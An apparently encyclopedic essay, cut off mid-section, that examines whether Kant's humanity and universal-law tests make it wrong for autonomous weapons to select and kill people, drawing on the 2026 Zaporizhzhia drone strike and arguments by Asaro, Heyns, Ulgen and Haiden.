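# Human Dignity and the Delegation of Lethal Decisions to Autonomous Weapons

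## Autonomous weapons, the decision to kill and the meaning of dignity

An autonomous weapon, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Navies have carried such weapons since the 1970s to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could. The ethical dispute is mostly about autonomous weapons that would target people. Critics fear that these weapons will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be held responsible for the mistakes, or that war will become too easy to start. A separate objection, based on dignity, is that letting a machine decide to kill a person wrongs that person even if the killing is lawful and accurate. Human dignity means the worth every person has as a person, which cannot be exchanged for anything else and does not depend on conduct or usefulness. The idea owes most to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804).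 Philosophers who accept it still disagree about whether it makes these weapons wrong, permissible or even preferable.

### Weapons that find their own targets

Official definitions of autonomous weapons focus on two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous when it does both without human intervention. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that the user of such a weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will fall. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".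 It expressly includes systems that a supervisor can override. Despite the similar wording of these definitions, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what the term means.

The remotely piloted drone is at one end of the range, with a pilot who watches a video feed and picks each target. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself, but towards something that a person has identified. US policy calls such a missile semi-autonomous, meaning that it engages only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Weapons further along the range find targets themselves while a person watches and can intervene, and nobody can call back the weapons at the far end.

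Writers on autonomous weapons distinguish between a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference between "on" and "out of" as mostly one of degree. It gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a zone. The commander can switch the gun off, as a human on the loop could, but once it is on it selects targets and fires by itself, too fast for a person to follow and react. The entry therefore counts it as out of the loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which both shoot down incoming projectiles.

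Missile defences of this sort are long established. In Ukraine, both armies also routinely fly drones with what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and software stays locked on it for the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. These drones do not choose their targets, so they do not meet the definition. In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described weapons that do as "not yet in widespread development" and noted that US policy does not prohibit them. Such weapons are attractive in a war with heavy jamming because they have no control link for an enemy to jam.

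The best-documented attack by such a weapon took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched a small drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, with no designated target and no radio link back. The drone's software chose a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people who were sheltering there. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) stresses that the targeting system was experimental. Both reports, like the one in Hindustan Times, rest on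 a single New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian commanders, who belong to one side of the war, and on specialists who examined the wreckage. The physical evidence was unusually good because the onboard computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the code that specified the drone's targets.

There is much less evidence for a bolder claim, that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off trial in which quadcopters flew to the front line, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they detected in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the cause of death was inferred from that. The report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони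 знищили російських військових*, leaves open whether the story is true and cites a Ukrainian commander whose own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

The account with weaker evidence is more relevant to the dignity objection. At Zaporizhzhia, the software was probably looking for gas tanks, and the people who died were bystanders killed when the weapon missed. The objection is chiefly about a machine that picks out a human being and kills that person as intended, and there is still little public evidence that this has happened.

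### Three choices inside "the decision to kill"

After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Ukraine's defence ministry said of its own AI-guided drones that a human makes the decision to use the technology. Both statements could be true of the same weapon, because people use "the decision to kill" to mean at least three different choices.

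The decision to kill involves three choices. The first is whether to use force at all in a particular place, on a particular day and with a particular weapon. The second is which class of targets to attack, such as armoured vehicles or men carrying rifles. The third is whether to fire at a particular person who comes into view. A machine makes none of these choices as a person would. "The machine decides" is shorthand for a process in which software compares sensor readings with stored patterns or rules, and a close enough match triggers the attack.

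| Weapon | Choice to use force | Choice of a class of targets | Choice of this target now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Commander | Commander | Pilot |
| Drone with last-mile autonomy | Commander | Commander | Operator, who designates the target before software takes over |
| Phalanx gun on a ship | Crew, by switching it on | Designers and crew, who set the criteria | Software |
| Drone at Zaporizhzhia | Operators, who sent it to an area | Whoever trained and loaded the software | Software |

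People who use an autonomous weapon let it choose the specific target and the moment to strike. US policy permits this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this judgement concerns how, when, where and why a weapon is employed, and does not require manual control. A commander who assesses the situation and launches the weapon has exercised that judgement, even if he never learns whom the weapon killed. An official who says that a human always decides and a critic who says that a machine does may therefore agree on every fact about the weapon.

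How much of the decision is left to the machine varies. An order to destroy any tank on one bridge within five minutes leaves the software almost nothing to decide, while an order to attack any armed man in a district over the next two days leaves it nearly everything. The American directive limits this discretion by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. The directive does not cover mines, which also strike whoever comes. Machine learning leaves more to the software, because engineers define a class of targets by giving it examples, and it may then apply a boundary that no person chose. Diplomats are seeking a standard they call meaningful human control, which still has no agreed definition. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026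 states gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument.

### Dignity as rank and dignity as worth

The Latin *dignitas* meant standing or prestige. A Roman senator had a great deal of it, a slave had none, and a man could earn more or lose it through disgrace. English adopted the word in the thirteenth century and kept that sense, which survives in "dignitary".

Kant used "dignity" for a worth that nobody can earn. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that everything has either a price, meaning that an equivalent can replace it, or a dignity, meaning that nothing can. He traced this worth to the capacity of rational beings to govern themselves by a moral law. Because he ascribed that capacity to persons as such, on his account everyone has equal dignity, nobody forfeits it by behaving badly, and an enemy soldier keeps it however useful his death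 would be.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, points out that this moral use of "dignity" is recent. He draws on Remy Debes, the editor of a history of the concept, who finds no moral use of the word in the American Declaration of Independence and almost none among the abolitionists or the campaigners for women's suffrage. On Debes's account, the English word did not mean unearned human worth until at least 1850, and that use remained rare well into the twentieth century. The term entered law after the Second World War. The preamble to the United Nations Charter (1945) mentions the dignity of the human person, and the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) calls all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights", but neither text defines the word.

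The idea of dignity has a short history, which does not make it false but helps explain why two people who invoke it against autonomous weapons may mean different things. One may mean that being killed by such a weapon is humiliating, the other that it treats a life as replaceable. Kant's version has an advantage because he tied it to tests of conduct that people can apply step by step, correctly or incorrectly. The humanity test requires us to treat persons always also as ends, never merely as means. The universal-law test requires us to act only on a maxim we could will everyone to act on. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, stating what the person does, in what situation and for what purpose.

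### Whom soldiers may kill

An objection to machine killing has to start from the fact that soldiers may already lawfully kill one another. *Jus in bello*, the rules on how to fight a war, applies regardless of which side is in the right. It gives combatants a right to fight and makes them lawful targets in return. Whether someone is a lawful target depends mostly on status, so an army may bomb a barracks at night and kill soldiers in their sleep. The permission ends when a soldier surrenders, or when wounds or sickness put him out of the fight.

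In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer gave the standard explanation of why soldiers may be attacked. He argued that soldiers on both sides have made themselves dangerous to each other, and so have given up the immunity from attack that everyone else keeps. Jeff McMahan objected in *Killing in War* (2009) that a soldier who defends his country against an aggressor has done nothing to give up that immunity, so the two sides are not morally equal. He still thought the law should treat them alike, since each side usually believes itself in the right. The dignity objection is that killing by machine wrongs even a person whom the enemy may lawfully kill, so it does not depend on whether Walzer or McMahan is right.

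Two principles limit what combatants may do to others. The principle of distinction allows them to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians, unless a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants fails to meet the principle of distinction, regardless of one's view of dignity.

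Neither principle protects the rifleman, whose death does not count as a harm in the proportionality calculation. The law does limit how he may be killed, since it forbids weapons that cause needless suffering, such as poison. This is a partial precedent for the dignity objection because it shows that some ways of killing a lawful target can still be forbidden. But as Baker notes in The Strategy Bridge, the existing rules deal almost entirely with physical harm and suffering, and a death by autonomous weapon may hurt no more than any other.

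### Objections that better machines could answer

In a 2018 report that Baker summarises, the ICRC divided the ethical objections to autonomous weapons into those that rest on the limits of technology and those that hold whatever the technology can do. Errors and unreliability fall into the first group. How serious they are depends on when and where the weapon is used. A weapon that cannot be trusted to pick out fighters in a crowded city may do well enough guarding a ship against incoming aircraft. A simple way to sort the objections is to imagine a machine that never mistakes its target and always obeys the law, and ask which objections remain.

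Conroy's remarks for a Red Cross conference panel, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), draw much the same distinction between the "inadequate machine", which has too little information to be accurate, and the "missing human", who has no part in the decision. Conroy treats inadequacy as a problem to be addressed through testing, investment and narrow limits on use, and thinks that autonomous weapons could come to comply with the law better than people do. Conroy answers the concern about the missing human differently, arguing that most modern weapons already leave a gap in time and space between a decision and its impact, and that commanders must know enough about a weapon to answer for what it does in that gap.

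Some objections rest partly on principle and partly on facts that could change or prove false. The ICRC lists the worry that nobody will be responsible for a wrongful killing among its principled objections, but that worry depends partly on machines being unpredictable, and engineers can make them more predictable. The worry that distance from the battlefield makes violence easier would apply even to a perfect machine, but it is a claim about how people and governments behave, and evidence could refute it.

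The dignity objection is presented as wholly independent of a weapon's performance. If it is, the miss at Zaporizhzhia does not support it, and a spotless record would not weaken it. The objection may still depend on technology, because if the wrong lies in the machine's inability to grasp what a human life is, a machine that did grasp it might not commit that wrong. *Warfare* imagines a weapon with something like moral agency, but adds that none exists. For existing weapons, better engineering affects the consequences of acting on the objection more than whether it is true. If such weapons one day spare civilians whom human soldiers would have killed, anyone who forbids them for the sake of the enemy combatant's dignity will have to justify those civilian deaths.

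## The humanity test: is a person killed by a machine treated as a thing?

Kant's humanity test forbids treating a person merely as a means. According to the best-known dignity arguments against autonomous weapons, a machine that selects and kills a person fails this test because it treats the person as a thing. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* reports that most of the writing on the subject then argues that killing without meaningful human control violates dignity, so it is morally prohibited and should therefore be illegal. The first step, that such killing violates dignity at all, needs the most defense.

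Suppose an infantryman is resting in a wood two kilometres behind the front, with his rifle across his knees. An enemy commander sends a munition to circle over the wood for an hour and attack anyone carrying a rifle. The software matches the man's outline and body heat to a stored signature, and the munition dives and kills him instantly. He is a combatant, he has not surrendered and there are no civilians nearby, so he is a lawful target. A mortar crew could also have killed him lawfully by shelling the wood after a scout reported soldiers there. If killing him with the munition wrongs him and killing him with the mortar would not, something about the machine has to explain the difference.

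### Why a human has to decide

The shortest argument comes from the roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes it in a 2018 article for a blog of the ICRC. To let a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human, Johnson and Axinn write, "is to abandon the concept of human dignity". Their reasoning can be set out in three lines:

1. Nobody may treat a rational being as if it were merely an object.
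2. Whoever programs a machine to kill a human treats a rational being as if it were merely an object.
3. So nobody may program a machine to kill a human.

Johnson and Axinn exclude accidents. A factory robot that crushes a worker does not offend against his dignity in this way, because nobody programmed it to kill him. People therefore commit the wrong when they build and program the weapon. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports their claim that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow the values of its programmers. This claim supports their argument less than it seems to, because if the munition merely carries out its programmers' values, then the programmers are treating the infantryman well or badly, and they may have thought hard about when a man in his position should die.

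Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives a reason why a human has to make the decision. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a campaign group for robot arms control, separates the question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the question of whether it ought to make them. His argument about the second question is roughly this:

1. Killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, which requires someone to consider whether it is justified in the case at hand.
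2. Considering this means interpreting rules, weighing conflicting accounts of the situation and answering for the result, and only human judgement can do that.
3. So nobody may hand the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process, however well the process performs.

Asaro supports the last clause with the example of a court. He understands due process as the right to question a rule and its application to your own case, and to appeal to human reason in doing so. A program that always reached the correct verdict would still deny the defendant that right. Asaro wants a treaty to require an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". He does not think putting a person at the end of the process is enough, because an untrained operator who approves a stream of targets under time pressure may be "no better than an automaton".

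The comparison with a court is strained, because no one would give the infantryman a hearing. The mortar crew do not ask whether this man in particular should die, and the law does not require them to. Asaro's demand may be that someone consider each person who will die, in which case the mortar crew fail as badly as the commander who sent the munition. Or it may be only that someone consider the attack on the soldiers in the wood, which the commander may have done.

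Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the United Nations expert on unlawful killings when he asked states in 2013 to suspend work on these weapons. In Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he concedes a good deal to the other side. He calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and accepts that machines might save many civilian lives. He still thinks that fully autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life and dignity, even if they came to surpass human targeting. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, quotes the passages that contain the core of the argument:

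1. Dignity entitles each person to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual.
2. Where killing is in question, taking a person seriously requires somebody to think about the particular case and sign off on the need for force.
3. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one.
4. So a machine that decides to kill someone denies him something his dignity entitles him to.

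Heyns calls being killed by an autonomous weapon "death by algorithm" and compares the victim to a pest to be got rid of. The victim, he adds, loses any chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, and the people in whose name the machine kills lose the chance to act as moral persons. Sharkey points out that Kant is less prominent in Heyns's 2017 article than in his earlier work, because the article relies mainly on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Heyns does not object to an autonomous weapon that stays under meaningful human control, so his argument depends heavily on how closely the person approving an attack must examine the particular case. The commander who released the munition approved an attack on armed men in one wood for one hour. Heyns presumably wants closer examination than that, but a mortar crew often has no more information about its targets. The victims of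 a mortar cannot plead with it either, so the lost chance to plead does not distinguish the two weapons.

### Replaceable and irreplaceable ends

The argument in Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, stays closest to Kant's own vocabulary. Ozlem Ulgen, a lawyer, starts from the contrast between what is replaceable and what has dignity, which Kant also drew between kinds of ends. Relative ends are the things that people happen to want or hope for, and persons are objective ends. The argument then runs:

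1. Every person is an objective end, and has dignity for that reason.
2. Anyone who kills with an autonomous weapon is pursuing a relative end, namely the removal of a target in the hope of preventing harm to others.
3. It is wrong to put a relative end above an objective one.
4. So it is wrong to kill with an autonomous weapon.

Ulgen would make an exception for weapons that can only track and identify people.

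This argument does not depend on the weapon being autonomous. The mortar crew also want to remove a target in the hope of preventing harm, so if the argument is sound, the mortar crew act wrongly too, as does anyone who kills in self-defence and any police officer who shoots a gunman. A pacifist could accept that conclusion, but Ulgen does not seem to, because the same article lists warfare and self-defence among the exceptional circumstances in which people may need to do harm. Pop objects more generally that if dignity is what Kant took it to be, every weapon that kills people attacks it. Pop found no satisfactory account in the literature of what makes autonomous weapons different.

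Treating "preventing harm" as a replaceable end is also a problem because the harm may be the deaths of other people, who are irreplaceable too. If the infantryman goes back to the front tomorrow and shoots three men, preventing that is hardly a matter of somebody's wants. Ulgen answers this kind of reasoning by saying that adding up lives treats the people sacrificed as mere objects. This is a good objection to killing a bystander to save five others, but a poor one to self-defence, because a person defending himself is not adding up lives and may shoot two attackers to save only himself.

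Ulgen's article describes dignity as something priceless that the weapon would extinguish, which makes it easy to treat dignity as a quantity that can be added up across people. If killing destroys a valuable thing, killing one person to save five would seem to leave more of it in the world. Kant's idea works better as a limit on how we may pursue our aims than as a good to preserve, and such a limit concerns how the killer treats the victim.

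Three remarks in the article might limit the argument to machines. Ulgen says that replacing a soldier with a machine creates a "hierarchy of human dignity", because the attacker's combatant is now safe and the target is not. *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Ulgen, 2020) likewise argues that these weapons deny the equality of persons. But an army whose guns outrange the enemy's also protects its own soldiers and not the other side's. If both armies used autonomous munitions, the inequality would disappear, but a munition would still kill an infantryman in the same way. Ulgen also objects that nobody kills face to face with these weapons. That was already true of most artillery, and the article counts remote pilots among those who do not have to face what they do.

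The more promising remark is that killing to prevent harm "may be reckless if alternatives and consequences are not considered". Software that matches signatures does not consider alternatives, so this could distinguish killing by a machine from killing by a person. The killing would then be wrong because it lacked deliberation, as Asaro and Heyns argue, and the ranking of ends would no longer matter.

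### What "merely as a means" can mean

Kant's standard example of using someone merely as a means is a false promise. A man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the trick works only if the lender does not know about it. Many readers of Kant therefore think you use a person merely as a means if he could not consent to the way you are treating him. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose view Sharkey summarises, speaks of using people for others' ends without their consent and with severe harm or a risk of it. On that basis, he thinks civilians have a stronger complaint about autonomous weapons than soldiers, who know what war involves and may have been able to opt out.

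Whether he volunteered or was conscripted, the infantryman has not consented to dying by any weapon, so if the test requires actual consent, the mortar fails it too. A weaker test would require only that he could accept the rule allowing enemy soldiers to attack each other without warning. He might well accept that rule, since it also protects him when he fires first. He might prefer the munition to the mortar if it is less likely to maim the friend sleeping next to him, or he might find the munition so horrible that he would rather face the shells. The idea of consent does not determine which he ought to prefer.

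It is also doubtful whether the enemy uses the infantryman at all. In 1989 the American philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished between harming people because their presence is useful to you and harming them because they are in your way. A general who bombs a town so that the inhabitants' terror will force a surrender is using the inhabitants. The commander who sent the munition would have been no worse off if the infantryman had stayed at home. Most killing of combatants therefore does not treat them as means, and the dignity objection does better to rely on the other half of Kant's test, which says that we must always also treat persons as ends.

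One way to fail that half is to give a person's worth no weight. You can give weight to the worth of an enemy even while trying to kill him. You accept his surrender, you do not choose a weapon that burns him slowly, and you leave him alone if his death would achieve nothing. The software gives no weight to anything, but the people behind it may. One commander asks whether the attack on the wood is needed, limits it to an hour and picks a munition that breaks off when it detects raised hands. Another releases two hundred of them over a district and thinks no more about it. The second commander has plainly treated his enemies as things, but it is much harder to say this of the first. Two mortar crews could differ in the same way. Critics such as Robert Sparrow reply that respect has to be directed at the particular enemy you are killing, which would count against both commanders.

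On another reading, the wrong lies in reducing a person to data. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* regards this as inherent in autonomous weapons that target people, and calls for a ban on them. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, whom Haiden quotes, argue that the software turns a human being into a statistically defined object that it can process. The infantryman dies because he fits a description, and anyone else who fitted it would have died in his place.

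The objection that the weapon reduces a person to data is probably closest to what people find repugnant about the weapon, and it has more to do with the machine than the other readings do. But turning a person into data cannot be wrong in itself. A hospital scanner does the same to patients, and people accept this because doctors use the data to treat them. The objection must be that the data was the whole basis for killing someone. But soldiers often have little more to go on, perhaps a helmet above a trench or a warm patch in a thermal sight, and the mortar crew have only coordinates.

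A sniper differs from both the mortar crew and the munition. Through his sight he might see that his target is about fifteen, or crying, and decide not to fire, although his orders don't cover either case. The munition responds only to the features its software can use. If the wrong is that nobody was able to notice such things, the objection also applies to much ordinary artillery. A critic could accept that and say that shelling people you cannot see has always been a little worse than we like to admit, but he would then be objecting to distant killing in general, not specifically to autonomous weapons.

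### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, has applied a test very like Kant's to a decision to kill. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister, as a last resort, to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft about to be used as a weapon against people on the ground. On 15 February 2006 the court declared that power void, both because the constitution did not let the federal government use the armed forces in this way and because the power violated human dignity.

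The court's reasoning about dignity concerned the passengers and crew, who would be helpless while the state killed them to save others. Haiden cites the judgment for the principle that the state may not use the people on board as a means of protecting the people on the ground. The court did not accept that the passengers' lives counted for less because they would probably die anyway, and it dismissed as unrealistic the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board an aircraft. It was especially critical of the suggestion that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it thought anyone who said so no longer saw them as human beings.

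The court took a different view of the hijackers, who chose to turn the aircraft into a weapon and could end the danger by giving up. When the state shoots them down, it holds them responsible for events they set in motion, and the court thought this respects their standing as people who act for themselves. Their dignity would therefore not prevent the state from shooting down an aircraft with only hijackers on board.

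A combatant fits neither description exactly. The infantryman resembles the hijackers in that he is part of the threat his enemy is fighting, and his death is not a means of rescuing someone else. This suggests that one can kill a combatant without treating him as an object, and the dignity objection has to allow this or it becomes pacifism. However, the hijacker is minutes away from committing mass murder by his own choice, while the infantryman is resting, and may be a conscript or may be defending his country against an invasion. Under the laws of war, he is a target because of his status, regardless of what he has chosen to do. It may therefore be partly a fiction that his enemy is holding him responsible for his own actions. The judgment does not settle the matter, because it concerned a power to be used in peacetime against a crime.

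The judgment is awkward for critics of autonomous weapons in another way, because the decision to shoot down the airliner would have been entirely human. A minister would have considered a particular aircraft, and a pilot would have carried out the order. Most deaths in war involve much less deliberation, yet the court still held that the state would be treating the passengers as objects because of its reason for killing them. To use the judgment against the munition, a critic has to add that the way a decision is reached can also treat a person as an object, even when there is sufficient reason to kill him.

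The passage about the hijackers gives the critic some support, because people hold one another responsible, and a signature match does not hold anyone responsible. A defender of the weapon can reply that people had already held enemy soldiers responsible when they decided that those soldiers were legitimate targets, and that the match only located one. The mortar crew would have to give much the same reply.

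### Kant on soldiers as machines

Kant complained that war turns people into machines, though he was thinking of the soldiers who fight. His 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* drafts a treaty to end war among states, and its third preliminary article says that standing armies should eventually disappear. One of his reasons, in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version (2010), is that paying men to kill or be killed seems to use them as "mere machines", tools in the hands of the state, which is hard to reconcile with their rights as human beings. The second article makes a similar complaint about states that hire out their soldiers to fight someone else's enemy, and so use people up like commodities.

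If it is wrong to use a man as a machine, that seems to support autonomous weapons, because a state could use machines instead of people. A state with a robot army would not need to pay anyone to be killed, and it would need far fewer people to do the killing. Anyone who cares about the humanity test has to take this argument seriously, because conscripts and mercenaries are persons too, and the test applies to how their own governments treat them as much as to how the enemy does.

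On Kant's view, the infantryman's own government may already be using him as a machine, but that does not justify the enemy in doing the same, and it has no bearing on which weapon the enemy should choose. The article also shows that Kant had a different remedy in mind, which was to replace the hired soldier with a citizen who has his own reasons to fight. He says that it is an entirely different matter when citizens voluntarily train from time to time to protect themselves and their country.

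Kant's other reason for abolishing standing armies would apply just as well to an army of machines. An army that is always ready for war threatens its neighbours, who enlarge their own armies until peace becomes more of a burden than a short war. He thought a large treasury could have the same effect, since money may be the most dependable weapon. A state that bought its fighters from a factory could turn money into force more directly than any state he knew. The passage therefore supports sparing soldiers but gives little support to building a robot army to do so.

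The remark is also a problem for critics of autonomous weapons. If a hired soldier who kills on command is a machine in the hands of the state, then having a human pull the trigger is not enough. Asaro makes a similar point about operators who approve targets too fast to think about them. A critic who wants human soldiers to do the killing has to name something, beyond being human, that soldiers under orders contribute at least some of the time.

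### Killing by something that feels nothing

Michael Haiden, a doctoral student in ethics at the University of Hohenheim, suggests that the missing contribution is consciousness. In an essay shortlisted for the 2025 Berggruen Prize, he imagines a far better machine than the munition over the wood. It deliberates at length, kills only to protect people and will risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone. It would take more account of human life than a frightened or exhausted soldier does. Haiden suspects that Heyns would still object to it. If so, Heyns's complaint cannot be that the machine does not think. Haiden proposes that the trouble is that there is nothing it is like to be the machine. It might work hard to keep the infantryman alive, but it could not grasp that he has a point of view of his own, and if it killed him it would not have to live with having done so.

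Haiden also bases dignity on consciousness. He follows the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who holds that we owe other people respect because each of them is the subject of a life and not a background character in ours. Haiden prefers this to Kant's account, which he takes to rest on the ability to set one's own ends, because a complex machine might do that without feeling anything and would then have dignity by that standard. A Kantian can answer that a machine that merely pursues goals would still lack dignity, because Kant required moral agency, meaning the ability to govern oneself by a moral law.

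Dignity seems to require more than a conscious killer. Suppose the commander had sent a trained attack dog into the wood. A dog is conscious, but hardly anyone would think the infantryman had died with more dignity because a dog killed him. The killer would need the kind of consciousness that can recognise another person as a person, which brings Haiden's proposal closer to Kant's. Mortar shells are not conscious either, and they escape the objection only because they do not decide anything. The munition over the wood decides only in the weak sense that it finds a match. The more weight one gives to the machine's lack of consciousness, the more it looks like an elaborate shell, and the more natural it is to say that the commander killed the infantryman.

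Haiden does not think his proposal proves the dignity objection right. He considers the fear that people who can kill at the press of a button will come to see their enemies as vermin, but replies that this is speculation about people and that good institutions might prevent it. As for pleading, he points out that a machine could be programmed to stop attacking anyone who throws down his weapon, and that surrendering to it might be safer and less degrading than surrendering to soldiers who may abuse their prisoners. He also thinks the people who launch the weapon keep their dignity as moral agents, because they still decide to launch it.

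Haiden finds one argument most promising: sending a machine to kill someone expresses disrespect. He compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. Even though she does her job conscientiously, the pianist has some reason to feel slighted. But he might also be pleased that the paper sent a critic with so many readers. Haiden concludes that what an act expresses depends on the story people tell about it, and that we have to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings before we can say whether autonomous weapons violate dignity.

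This may concede more to the objection than Haiden intends. People in different places also disagree about what counts as disrespect towards a corpse, but it is still wrong to treat one in a way that everyone around you understands as contempt. If most people see killing by machine as contempt for the victim, that is a reason against it now. But Johnson and Axinn, Asaro, Heyns and Ulgen wanted a stronger reason, one that would hold whatever people came to think. After twenty years of such weapons, people might see nothing contemptuous in them.

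## The universal-law test: could everyone adopt a rule of machine killing?

Kant's universal-law test concerns the killer's reasoning, while the humanity test concerns how he treats his victim. The killer has to imagine that everyone adopts the rule he is acting on, and check whether he could still act on it without contradicting himself. If he could not, he is relying on other people not to behave as he does. Applying the test to autonomous weapons requires no theory of what machines understand or whether they feel anything, so it might avoid the disputes that stall the humanity test.

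### The lying promise

Kant's model case is again the borrower who makes a false promise. He can test his plan in three steps:

1. He states his maxim. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, puts it roughly like this: when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone who is short of cash and wants easy money does the same.
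3. He looks for a contradiction, either within that world or between that world and something he cannot help willing.

He soon finds one. Lenders in the imagined world do not believe such promises, so he would be relying on a means that he knows does not work. Olson (2026) explains in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that Kant wanted to know whether the man *can* will that world together with his own plan. Whether he would enjoy living there matters for the Golden Rule, but not for Kant's test.

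Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means in this test. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would become impossible once everyone did it, as promising does once nobody believes promises. That reading doesn't rule out killing, because people can go on killing however many others do it. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying child so that she can sleep. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard therefore defended a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. Olson, a computer scientist, applies this to a woman who murders a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If every candidate did the same, somebody would murder her too. Killing in war would also remain possible if everyone did it, so the practical reading is the useful one here.

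A maxim can also fail because of a conflict within the agent's will. Someone who never helps anyone, to have more leisure, wills a world in which nobody helps her either. But nobody survives infancy without help, and she has to be alive to will anything. Kantians draw a looser duty from this kind of conflict. She only has to help some people some of the time, whereas the borrower must never make his false promise.

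### Rules that a machine makes for itself

Ulgen sets a fuller standard, under which a rule that everyone could adopt must be desirable, doable and valuable in itself. "Doable" draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that a rule must be understandable to other people and must guide what they do. The rule must also be what Korsgaard calls "public and shareable", so nobody can approve it by private judgement alone. The duty not to steal meets this standard, because if stealing were right, nobody could be secure in owning anything.

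Ulgen applies the standard mainly to the rules a learning machine would generate. Such a machine keeps forming rules from experience after its designers have finished, and nobody can be certain what it will do. She concludes that this process cannot produce rules fit for everyone to adopt, and she likens the result to a will that follows its desires without constraint. She objects less to people setting the rules themselves and using a machine to help carry them out, though she worries about hacking and lost communications.

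Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, describe a related difficulty with an ambulance whose neural network decides when to sound the siren. The designer's rule is to use the siren whenever the network indicates it. To test that rule, he would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed it, which is hard when he cannot see how the network reaches its decisions. Similarly, a commander whose munition attacks whatever a network classes as a combatant cannot fully state the rule that determines who will be killed.

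This is a serious problem for weapons that keep learning after launch, but a smaller one if an army trains the software, freezes it and tests it. The munition circling over the infantryman's wood follows a rule that is very easy to state and share: for one hour, attack anyone here who carries a rifle. The enemy could understand that rule and adopt it. A sniper's sense of when to hold fire is much harder to put into words, so a test that requires a rule others can state and share may favour a simple machine over a good soldier.

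Ulgen also regards the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as a way of making rules universal. In *Rethinking Norms in Times of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Hoffberger-Pippan (2022) finds that various states in these talks defend human control on grounds of duty rather than results, and sees Kant's influence in this. But governments could agree on a rule that fails Kant's test, or refuse one that passes it. The rule inside a machine also differs from the maxim of the state that sends it, since a state could have a bad reason for sending a machine with excellent rules.

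### When every army spares its soldiers

Suppose a state's maxim is "To spare my soldiers, I will let machines choose which enemies to kill," and every army at war adopts it. Most infantry patrols disappear from the front, and the machines target whoever is left, such as drone crews, drivers and a soldier resting in the woods. Whether the maxim then defeats its own purpose depends on what "spare" means.

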